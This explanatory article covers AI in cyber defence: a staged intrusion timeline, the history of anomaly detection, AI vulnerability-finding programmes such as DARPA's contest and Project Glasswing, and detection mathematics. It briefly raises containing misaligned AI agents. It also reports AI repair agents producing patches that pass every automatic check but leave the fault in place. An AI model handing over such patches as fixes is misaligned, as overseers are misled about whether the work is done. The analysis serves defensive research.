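# AI in cyber defence: catching intruders and insiders, fixing flaws first, and containing misaligned agents

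## How a break-in unfolds and where a defender can act

Cyber defence means keeping unauthorised people out of computer systems and limiting the harm when they get in. Defenders now use artificial intelligence (AI) for both. Some AI tools search code for flaws and write the repairs. Others monitor activity on a company's machines for signs of an intruder or of an employee abusing their access. Companies have also begun to give language models their own accounts and tools, raising a newer worry that a model could misuse that access as a person might.

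The attack below is an invented example. The victim makes industrial valves, employs 400 people and has an IT department of four. The timings come from Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which analyses 661 cases that the security company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these cases, 84% were at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos sells monitoring and emergency response, so its data covers only victims who bought one or the other. The timings are medians from different groups of cases, so any single real intrusion may not have followed this timeline.

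### Monday, 7 p.m.: the firewall

The valve maker's network connects to the internet through a firewall, a device that filters traffic in and out and lets staff connect from home. The firewall's software has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Here, a stranger can send a specially built request that makes the device run their commands. The code that sends such a request is called an exploit. Months ago the firewall's manufacturer released a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The firewall remains vulnerable until someone installs the patch, which would cut off everyone's remote access for an hour, and nobody has done so yet.

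Installing the patch would have stopped the break-in at this point. But attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists, which makes it a zero-day. How often that happens depends on what one counts. In the attacks where Sophos could identify the flaw, the median gap between the patch or public warning and the attack was 322 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came on average a week before the patch. Both figures can be right, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw early and still be using it a year later against anyone who never installed the fix.

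The other defences can do less at 7 p.m. Any detector needs telemetry, the records that machines, networks and accounts produce about what happens on them. Kutscher points out that firewalls and routers typically lack the monitoring software that runs on a laptop, and Sophos found firewalls that by default kept their logs for seven days, or in some cases 24 hours. Monitoring employees shows nothing yet, because the intruder has not touched an employee's account. Containment, limiting in advance what an intruder can reach and damage, might have helped a little if the firewall had stored no passwords worth stealing.

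### 7:30 p.m.: the purchasing clerk's password

The intruder finds a purchasing clerk's stored username and password and signs in as her. From this point on, the intruder is using a valid login and not exploiting a software flaw, so patching software won't stop them.

Many intrusions begin at this step and bypass the firewall, though the main sources disagree on how many. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to what it calls identity (passwords stolen or guessed, phishing, stolen sign-in tokens) and only 16% to exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, lists exploits as the first step in 31% and credential abuse in 13%. The figures differ partly because Verizon counts phishing separately, at 16%, while Sophos includes it in identity. Sophos's cases also come mostly from small firms. Credential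 abuse can also occur later in an attack. Passwork, which sells password managers, notes that it appears at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so even a company that patched perfectly would still be exposed to it.

The simplest barrier here is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). Microsoft sells sign-in systems, and its figure is a share of all attempts, so it is weak evidence of how well the barrier stops a determined attacker. Some groups get past the second factor by phoning the help desk and persuading staff to help them, as Kutscher describes. Still, multifactor authentication was lacking in 59% of the Sophos cases, and the valve maker doesn't have it either.

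Signature-based detectors look for fixed patterns that identify known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. They would miss a thief who signs in with the clerk's own password, because it matches no signature. Anomaly detectors learn what is normal and flag departures from it. The clerk usually signs in at eight in the morning from the same town, so tonight's sign-in, at half past seven from a rented server abroad, is a departure. Insider monitoring applies the same idea to each account, often comparing it with the accounts of colleagues in similar jobs. It can detect odd behaviour whether the clerk or a thief is using the account.

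### 10:24 p.m.: the directory server

In the median Sophos case, the attacker tried to reach the directory server 3.4 hours after getting in. This server, which runs Microsoft's Active Directory in most Windows networks, stores accounts and their permissions. Whoever controls it can create an administrator account and open nearly any machine in the company. The intruder gets there by moving between computers with remote desktop, the ordinary Windows tool for operating one machine from another. Attackers used it inside the network in 66% of the cases. Along the way, the intruder takes over an account that still has administrator rights someone granted for a short project and forgot to remove.

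Patching helps less at this stage than one might expect. In *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the Center for Internet Security, which publishes standards for setting up systems safely, cites Verizon data showing that 83% of the incidents in which an attacker gained higher privileges involved no exploited vulnerability. The attackers relied on loose settings, excessive permissions and stolen passwords. Containment directly addresses all of these. Under least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, the forgotten administrator would not exist and a clerk's laptop could not open a remote desktop on a server. Some of these measures cost almost nothing. Sophos advises companies to block the programming language Python on machines that do not need it, because the attackers' most-used toolkit runs on it.

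At 10:31 a detector does send an alert, a message that an event should be checked. In a large company, alerts go to a security operations centre, a team that investigates and responds to them, often around the clock. The valve maker's alerts go to a shared inbox, where an administrator finds this one among sixty others on Tuesday morning. The administrator assumes it is routine malware, deletes the file named in the alert and closes the ticket.

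Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. According to Kutscher, the median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools as it enters. This is why defenders are advised to treat a routine malware alert as a warning of a more serious attack. Human monitoring does seem to help. The median dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and the victim's discovery of it, was two days among customers whose systems Sophos monitored and five among those who called its emergency team. Firms that pay for monitoring probably differ from the others in other ways too, so monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

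### Friday, 2 a.m.: the drawings, then everything else

The intruder looks around for about 79 hours after entry, then copies the company's valve drawings, payroll and contracts to a server abroad. A detector that tracks outgoing volume could catch this. Insider monitoring could too, because the intruder is using a purchasing account to open four thousand drawings in a night, which no one in purchasing has ever done. Containment would have kept that account from reaching the drawings at all. In the Sophos data, attacks were detected a median of 1.87 hours after the data was stolen.

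At 3:42 a.m. screens across the company go dark except for a demand for money. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker can unlock them, figured in 48% of the breaches that Verizon examined. In the Sophos cases, attackers launched 88% of it outside business hours. Attackers also try to prevent recovery. Kutscher reports groups that delete cloud backups and encrypt the storage beneath a company's virtual machines, which disables all of those machines at once. Defenders can keep backups under separate logins in storage that no one can alter, and use software that cuts a machine off the network within seconds of the first mass encryption. Good backups let a company refuse to pay, and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay. But backups can't stop an attacker from publishing stolen files, such as the company's drawings. Sophos found that in nearly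 half of the ransomware cases with confirmed theft, the data was made public within 19.5 days.

The valve maker had roughly 80 hours in which someone could have stepped in, but some attacks move faster. Microsoft (2026) describes a group that went from exploiting an internet-facing flaw to deploying ransomware in as little as 24 hours, which for the valve maker would have meant Tuesday evening. Spies tend to stay much longer. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage, and nearly 400 for one backdoor that runs on network devices. By then, a company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days has no record of how the intruder got in.

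### From billing records to intrusion detection

The consultant James Anderson wrote *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) for a customer whose mainframes already kept audit trails, records of who ran which job and when. The mainframes kept these records for accounting, and staff reviewed them weekly or monthly. They seldom met the needs of security officers. Anderson proposed using the same records to work out a "normal" range for each user and sending the security officer a report of the exceptions.

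One of his examples needs only a count of sign-ins for each hour of the day. Let A be a user's usual count for a given hour and B the count on the day in question. The day's score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{24} (A_i - B_i)^2$$

and a high score means the person, or someone using the person's name, kept strange hours. Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and Anderson expected the officer to look into the 107 and the 41. For quantities such as connection time his prototype flagged any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the user's average. (He took that to be the outer five percent; if the values follow a normal curve it is nearer one.) He was frank about where the method gives out. Someone who works at all hours has no abnormal hours.

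Anderson also sorted the people a defender might look for by how hard they are to find. The masquerader uses somebody else's account, as the valve maker's intruder does, and shows up as extra activity on top of the owner's. A legitimate user who abuses real access is harder to find because the hours and files may look normal, and Anderson thought small abuses would escape any statistical test. The clandestine user is the hardest to find because he controls the machine well enough to stop it recording. Anderson suggested keeping separate records for each major component, so that such a user would have to disable all of them.

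Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general design in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her system takes in records of subjects (users, or programs acting for them) doing things to objects (files, programs, devices). It keeps a statistical profile of how each subject normally treats each object, compares new records with the profiles, and applies rules for responding to mismatches. The design doesn't depend on a particular computer or flaw, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, which a signature cannot. It assumes that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves using the system abnormally. This is plausible but incomplete, because a patient thief can imitate an ordinary user, and legitimate users do unusual things every day.

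### Four views on where to put the effort

People who agree on all the facts above still disagree about what the valve maker should have bought.

- **Fix flaws first.** The cheapest time to stop an intrusion is before it starts, and most attackers come in through something a defender could have closed. AI should therefore go into finding vulnerabilities and getting patches written and installed before anyone exploits them.
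- **Catch intruders in the act.** Some flaw will always be open and some password will always leak, so a defender should assume that intruders get in and concentrate on noticing them within minutes. AI can read far more telemetry than any team of people and can learn what normal looks like.
- **Watch insiders.** An employee, contractor or program with legitimate access needs no exploit and passes every check at the door. The only thing that gives such an insider away is behaviour, so defenders should compare each account with its own past and with its peers.
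- **Contain by design.** Detectors miss things, so a company should arrange its systems such that an intruder nobody notices can still reach very little. The same engineering would apply to a misaligned agent, an AI system that pursues aims its operators did not intend.

Defenders can combine these approaches, and Kutscher's advice to companies includes least privilege, isolated backups and anomaly detection. The measures also support one another. For example, anyone misusing an account with narrow permissions has to try to exceed them to do harm, which makes the misuse easier to spot. But a four-person IT department has limited time, and an evening spent patching the firewall leaves alerts unread. Tighter permissions also bring complaints from colleagues who can no longer open a file. Storing logs costs money, though Sophos considers skimping on it a false economy. Sophos, which sells both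 prevention and detection products, also concludes that "Prevention still beats detection".

How to divide the hours depends on a handful of questions to which the four camps give different answers:

- Can patches reach the machines that need them before attackers do, now that AI speeds up the search for flaws on both sides?
- Can a detector that learns what is normal be accurate enough to act on, when nearly everything it sees is harmless?
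- If an attack takes hours or minutes, can software investigate and respond without waiting for a person, and who answers for it when it shuts down the wrong machine?
- Does AI, on balance, do more for attackers or for defenders?
- Do the walls hold when the thing inside them is an AI agent that is itself good at finding flaws?

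## The case for finding and fixing flaws first

The valve maker lost its files through a flaw that the firewall's manufacturer had already patched. If an engineer at the manufacturer had found and fixed the flaw before the first firewall shipped, nobody could have used it against the valve maker or any other customer, and no administrator would have had to guess whether an alert mattered. A detector has to identify each new intruder, and someone has to spend time on every false alarm. Repairing a flaw stops every attacker who would have used it, including ones nobody has heard of, and raises no alarms. It also protects everyone who runs the repaired version, which matters most to small firms that can't afford a detection team.

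The usual objection to fixing flaws first is that an attacker needs only one open flaw, while a defender has to close them all. *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026 by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepts that this has been true so far. It attributes the imbalance to automated tools missing many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay such a person for months to find one flaw, but no defender could pay experts to read everything. If a model can cheaply find whatever an expert can, those months of work give the attacker much less of an advantage. Fixing flaws still doesn't stop an intruder with a stolen password, so this is an argument for doing it first, not for relying on it alone.

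### From a suspicion to a released fix

Finding a flaw is the first part of a longer job, and AI now takes some part in nearly all of it.

Finding and fixing flaws starts with scanning the code. The established automatic method is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing does badly when the software accepts only a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or a compressed file, because the software rejects nearly every randomly changed input before it reaches the deeper code. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write an input that gets through. The two methods also complement each other, since a fuzzer can take a model's input that almost triggers a flaw and vary it until it does.

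Next, someone has to reproduce the flaw. The best evidence is an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave. Without one, a maintainer (the person responsible for the software) has only an AI system's unconfirmed report. Testing an input once may not be enough. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that crashed the program only on the second run, so AI systems that tested their input once discarded a correct answer.

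The next step is triage, in which someone judges how much an attacker would gain from the flaw and how easily, and checks whether the report duplicates an earlier one. The finder then sends the confirmed flaw privately to the maintainer. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

To write a patch, the model works out the root cause, changes the code, rebuilds the program and runs the crashing input again. It also runs the project's own tests to check that the repair hasn't broken something else. If any check fails, the model uses the error messages to try again. Some systems also fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or ask a second model whether the patch removes the cause or only hides the crash. Finally, the maintainer accepts the change and releases a new version, usually with a public advisory. Users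 then have to install it, and many are slow to do so.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest to automate this sequence was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. They wrote most of the flaws afresh so that a model could not reproduce a known answer from its training data. The seven finalist teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help.

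Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the resulting 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63; the systems patched 80% of the 54 they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and 12.

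DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, including a crashing input with no patch. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, which may still be cheap for such widely used software.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had competed, reexamined the results to see how much of this was new. An ordinary fuzzer running on many processors could find 34 of the 63 flaws in good conditions. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to need more structure. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to language models. The scores, however, depended heavily on reliability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against the runner-up's 219.4, mainly because its system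 kept running after those of close rivals had stopped working.

More worryingly, AI repair agents often write patches that pass every automatic check but are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents a crashing input for each flaw and kept the patches that passed all the checks. Two human reviewers then read those patches and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. For example, an agent might fix an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic alone. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The top two contest systems did better, with 84% and 79% of their patches correct, but two other finalists got only 32% and 23% right. Newer models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but passing tests will never guarantee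 that a repair is correct, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

All seven teams in the contest published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. After Chin and colleagues rebuilt the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

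### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had kept this model from the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let defenders repair important software before similar models became common. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

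Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, gives the first results. The project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, including 400 found by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Outsiders can't check most of these findings. Anthropic gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

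Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those serious candidates. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical severity. If the rest are confirmed at the same rate, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity, and so set up a fake bank page that looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it.

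Most of the other flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow cases.

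Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still inside the 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. The people fixing the flaws also had more work than they could handle.

Later figures help to weigh these reasons. The 530 and the 75 cover only serious flaws, while Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity, so the fair comparison is between dashboard totals from two dates. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

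| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, more than five months before November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch, so the 90-day window can't be the main reason for the gap between reports and patches. Some of the gap comes from unannounced fixes, duplicates that Anthropic later found in its own reports, and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. The rest seems to come from maintainers being overloaded. They had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so they had at least seen most of them.

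Repairs went much faster where the code's owner employed people to make them. Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, all in time for a single release, Firefox 150. They put everything else aside to do it and advise other teams to do the same. Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, which used a weaker public model, helped companies patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Repairs are limited by the time of people who know a program well enough to change it safely, and much open-source software has only a few such volunteers.

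### Doubts about the numbers

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, published in April, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the figure "an extraordinary number". He was more critical in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that "almost none" of the newly found flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

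Secrecy about unpatched flaws is normal, since the details would help attackers. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later check that the finding hasn't been rewritten, but the fingerprint can't show that the flaw was worth finding. On the comparison between models, Schneier offered no test to support his denial, and Anthropic's evidence is thin too. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and Anthropic compares this with the later 271. Mozilla does not give the time or computing power used for each search, so the better model may account for only part of the difference. If Schneier is right, repair is more urgent, because attackers could find the same flaws with models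 that anyone can use.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed the public records about five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% at high or critical severity, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings. Three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

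Five reports about one program are too few to outweigh 6,376 reviews, of which the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% by November. But "confirmed" includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The number of patches is a better measure of what the project has done for users, and Anthropic also calls it the more reliable one.

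### Reports that come with a patch

If repairs are the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is for whoever finds a flaw to supply the fix too. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent, does this. According to Google DeepMind (2025), open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender in its first six months. It can also rewrite working code to remove a whole class of flaw before anyone finds an example of it.

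In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When the fuzzer crashes a program, CodeMender receives the crash details and the code, then tries several explanations in parallel before writing a patch. Starting from a crash avoids most of the false reports that maintainers complain about. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that many AI-written patches take more effort to review than they are worth. Google's engineers therefore read every patch before sending it, and they send nothing to projects that ban AI-written code.

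For now the service handles only memory errors in C and C++, the kind of flaw that fuzzers find most easily. Google hasn't published how many of the new patches maintainers accept, so it's unclear whether the service saves them work. The personal review is temporary, but the wrong patches in DARPA's contest suggest that Google should be slow to drop it. Google also sells CodeMender to companies, where a developer also approves each patch, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

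### Whether flaws run out

All this work assumes that fixing flaws leaves attackers with significantly fewer to use. Fixing 271 flaws is a large step if a program contains a few hundred, but if the supply is practically endless, attackers will just use others. Mozilla says "defects are finite", but researchers were arguing about this long before language models.

The sceptical case dates from 2004, when Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the search for flaws did any measurable good. Publishing a flaw does some harm even when the patch comes out the same day, because attackers read the announcement and many users are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of the resulting break-ins $C_{pub}$. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no break-ins at all. But with some probability $p_r$ somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumed, to be generous to the other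 side, that this somebody is always an attacker, who exploits it in secret at a cost of $C_{priv}$ until it becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, publishing a flaw reduces expected damage only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

The chance of rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are. If there are very many, two people searching at random will rarely find the same one. If there are few, fixing them should leave noticeably fewer to find, and reports about any given version of a program should tail off. Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government database. He found no significant trend in any of four operating systems. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he combined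 all the data, using a method he knew exaggerated the decline, the average flaw lasted about four years, which implies about a 22% chance of rediscovery in any one year. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort going into finding flaws.

Critics disputed the assumption that people find flaws at random. One researcher objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a thread named after the paper, Rescorla (2004) called this an open question that needed more study.

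Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They traced each flaw through the project's history to the version that introduced it. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they estimated with a statistical model that about two thirds of the old flaws had been found. The decline was slow, however, and half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to turn up. Using less data, Ozment (2005) had predicted a faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

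OpenBSD was close to a best case, and the study did not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports would also fall if researchers lost interest. Still, a longer study reached a similar conclusion. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD to 2020, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable with age. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so new versions keep adding flaws.

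Firefox had been growing safer for years, yet a new tool found 271 flaws in it within months. A fall in reports may therefore mean only that people have found the flaws their current tools can detect. Mozilla thinks this was the last such jump in discoveries, because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model and one browser.

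AI also changes the terms in Rescorla's inequality. If many people run similar models over the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so leaving a flaw undisclosed becomes riskier. This has started to happen. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, that the AI security firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that were patched before Anthropic reported them. In these cases the other finder reported or fixed the flaw, but an attacker with a similar model would have kept it secret. Rescorla wrote that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and that faster patching would strengthen the case for publication. That case would be weaker if attackers built exploits faster.

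His model also assumes that a patch is ready when the flaw becomes public. This no longer holds with 5,087 reports and 629 known patches, and the 90-day limit forces someone to either publish an unpatched flaw or keep extending the deadline. The number of flaws in a program falls only when its maintainers fix them faster than its developers add new ones. Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them makes the queue longer. AI also writes a growing share of new code, and Mozilla warns that programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

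## The case for catching intruders in the act

Maintainers won't empty that queue soon, and some intruders don't need a flaw. But once inside, an intruder who wants to steal or destroy a company's files has to look around, move between machines and open or copy them, and most of those steps leave a record. A defender who reads the records fast enough can step in before the damage is done, whether the intruder used a known flaw, an unknown one or an employee's password.

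*Why Patching Vulnerabilities Is No Longer Enough*, by David Bray and Jeff Frazier, argues strongly for this view. Bray was chief information officer of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Frazier ran Microsoft's public sector business. They want security based on "patterns of life", their name for anomaly detection applied to every user, device and system as events happen. They argue that Project Glasswing protects only the systems its participants scan, while attackers with similar models can search everything else. Patching also does nothing against "living off the land", where an intruder uses tools the company already has, such as PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. No patch will remove PowerShell, because administrators need it, but an account that suddenly uses it at three in the morning to list the company's directory servers is worth investigating.

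Their evidence is weaker than their argument. Their main historical case is the flood of comments that bots sent the FCC in 2017, but the bots used a public consultation and didn't have to break into a network. They also recommend a specific product from the company DeepTempo, and claim that this kind of tool has false positive rates "below 1 to 5 percent" without citing a test. Even a 1% rate would produce a great many false alarms on a network with millions of events a day. Both men's biographies list investing or advisory roles in technology companies. Neither mentions DeepTempo, though Bray's doesn't name the twelve start-ups he has led or advised.

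Newer data weakens one part of the case, the idea that most intruders log in with stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years. The share for exploits rose from 20% to 31%. Security Point Break (2026) adds that some of the fall in credential abuse reflects a change in how Verizon counts. Mandiant's cases show a similar pattern, with exploits at 32% and stolen credentials at 9%, according to a news summary of *M-Trends 2026*. These figures are a good reason to patch, but they do less to weaken the case for detection, which rests on what intruders do after entry, when they rely heavily on valid accounts and ordinary tools. When attackers exploit a flaw before its patch exists, those later steps are the only ones a defender can hope to notice.

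Attackers who use AI leave records too. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs an AI-run intrusion into Amazon's cloud from the company's logs. At one point the intruder made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, faster than any person could type. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, built two detections from the logs. Speed is only a partial clue, since harmless scripts are also fast and an attacker can slow down.

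### From events to numbers

Most detection uses four kinds of telemetry. Network records show which machine connected to which, for how long, and how much data they exchanged. Endpoint records, collected by software on laptops and servers, show which programs started, what started them and which files they touched. Sign-in records give the account, time, place and device. Cloud records list the requests that accounts send to a cloud provider's services.

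A learning program can't use these directly, so an engineer first picks a unit, such as one session or one hour of one account, and summarises it as a list of numbers called features. For the valve maker's purchasing clerk, the list for Friday at 2 a.m. might include the hour, the distance from her usual town, the number of files opened (4,000), the share of those files her account had never opened before (nearly all) and the number of gigabytes sent out of the company.

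The choice of features determines much of what a detector can find. Hourly counts make the theft of 4,000 drawings in one night obvious, but a thief who takes ten a day for a year looks ordinary in every hour. If no feature records where outgoing data goes, the detector can't distinguish a backup from a theft of the same size.

### Learning from past attacks

With a large enough collection of sessions that people have labelled harmless or malicious, an engineer can train a supervised classifier. The model produces a probability $p$ that a session is an attack. The label $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

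$$L = -\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

An attack that the model gives a 99% probability of being an attack adds about 0.01 to the training loss, while one given 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes influence training the most. According to *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026), supervised models have the highest reported detection scores in the field. The paper still uses an unsupervised method, because it needs no labels and copes better with unfamiliar attacks.

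A classifier trained on password guessing and network scanning has had no reason to learn what data theft looks like. A fair test therefore leaves one category of attack out of the training data and then checks the model on that category alone, mixed with normal traffic. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses this procedure. (Researchers in this field often call any attack missing from the training data a zero-day, even if it exploits no unpatched flaw.)

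Labels also arrive late because they come from breach logs, malware samples and incident reports. A model trained on them is therefore always somewhat behind current attacks, as Nishawn Smagh of the security company GreyNoise argues in ExecutiveBiz's *GreyNoise Report Warns AI Models May Lag Behind Emerging Cyber Threats*. The delay is real, though GreyNoise benefits if customers believe this, since it sells data on what attackers are doing now.

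### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detectors avoid the labelling problem by learning only from ordinary activity. The simplest kind of score adds up how rare each feature is. Suppose an administrator's account uses a certain server in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and is active between two and three in the morning in 1 of 200. Tonight it does both. The surprise of an event with probability $P$ is $\log_2(1/P)$, measured in bits, and each extra bit means an event half as likely. If the server and the hour are independent, the surprises add:

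$$\log_2(10{,}000) + \log_2(200) \approx 13.3 + 7.6 = 20.9 \text{ bits}$$

That is one session in two million. A company with 2,000 such sessions a day would expect a score this high about once in 1,000 days, so it would probably send someone to look.

But suppose the administrator only ever uses that server to check an overnight backup, which finishes at two. Once we know the session involves the server, the hour is no surprise at all. The correct sum uses the probability of the hour given the server:

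$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{server})} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{hour}\mid\text{server})} = 13.3 + 0 = 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

The true figure is one session in 10,000, so the same company would see this "one in two million" event every five days. The same error can also cause an attack to be missed. If the account's late sessions have always been for email from home and its server sessions have always been at midday, a server session at 2 a.m. is rarer than the simple sum suggests.

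Even a correct score measures only how unusual a session is, and harmless sessions can be very unusual. An event that has never occurred has an estimated probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise, so practical systems assign every event at least a small probability.

An isolation forest measures rarity without estimating probabilities. To build each tree, it picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on each part until every session is alone. Suppose all but one of the sessions opened between 0 and 60 files, and the last opened 4,000. A random cut between 0 and 4,000 has a 98.5% chance of landing above 60, which isolates the odd session with one cut. An ordinary session takes about ten cuts in a tree built from 256 sessions. The forest averages this count over many trees and gives high anomaly scores to sessions that take few cuts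 to isolate.

The method works badly on attacks that look ordinary in every feature. *AegisUI* (2026) tested detectors on the screens that AI agents build for their users, some of which carried hidden attacks. The forest mainly caught extreme values and missed attacks whose features stayed within the normal range, such as a screen with one or two misleading button labels.

Autoencoders can pick up on combinations of features. An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. If it has trained only on harmless sessions, it learns the regularities among them, perhaps that the backup server goes with the small hours, and it rebuilds sessions that follow the pattern well. A session that breaks the pattern comes out wrong. For $d$ features $x_i$ and rebuilt values $\hat{x}_i$, a common score is

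$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

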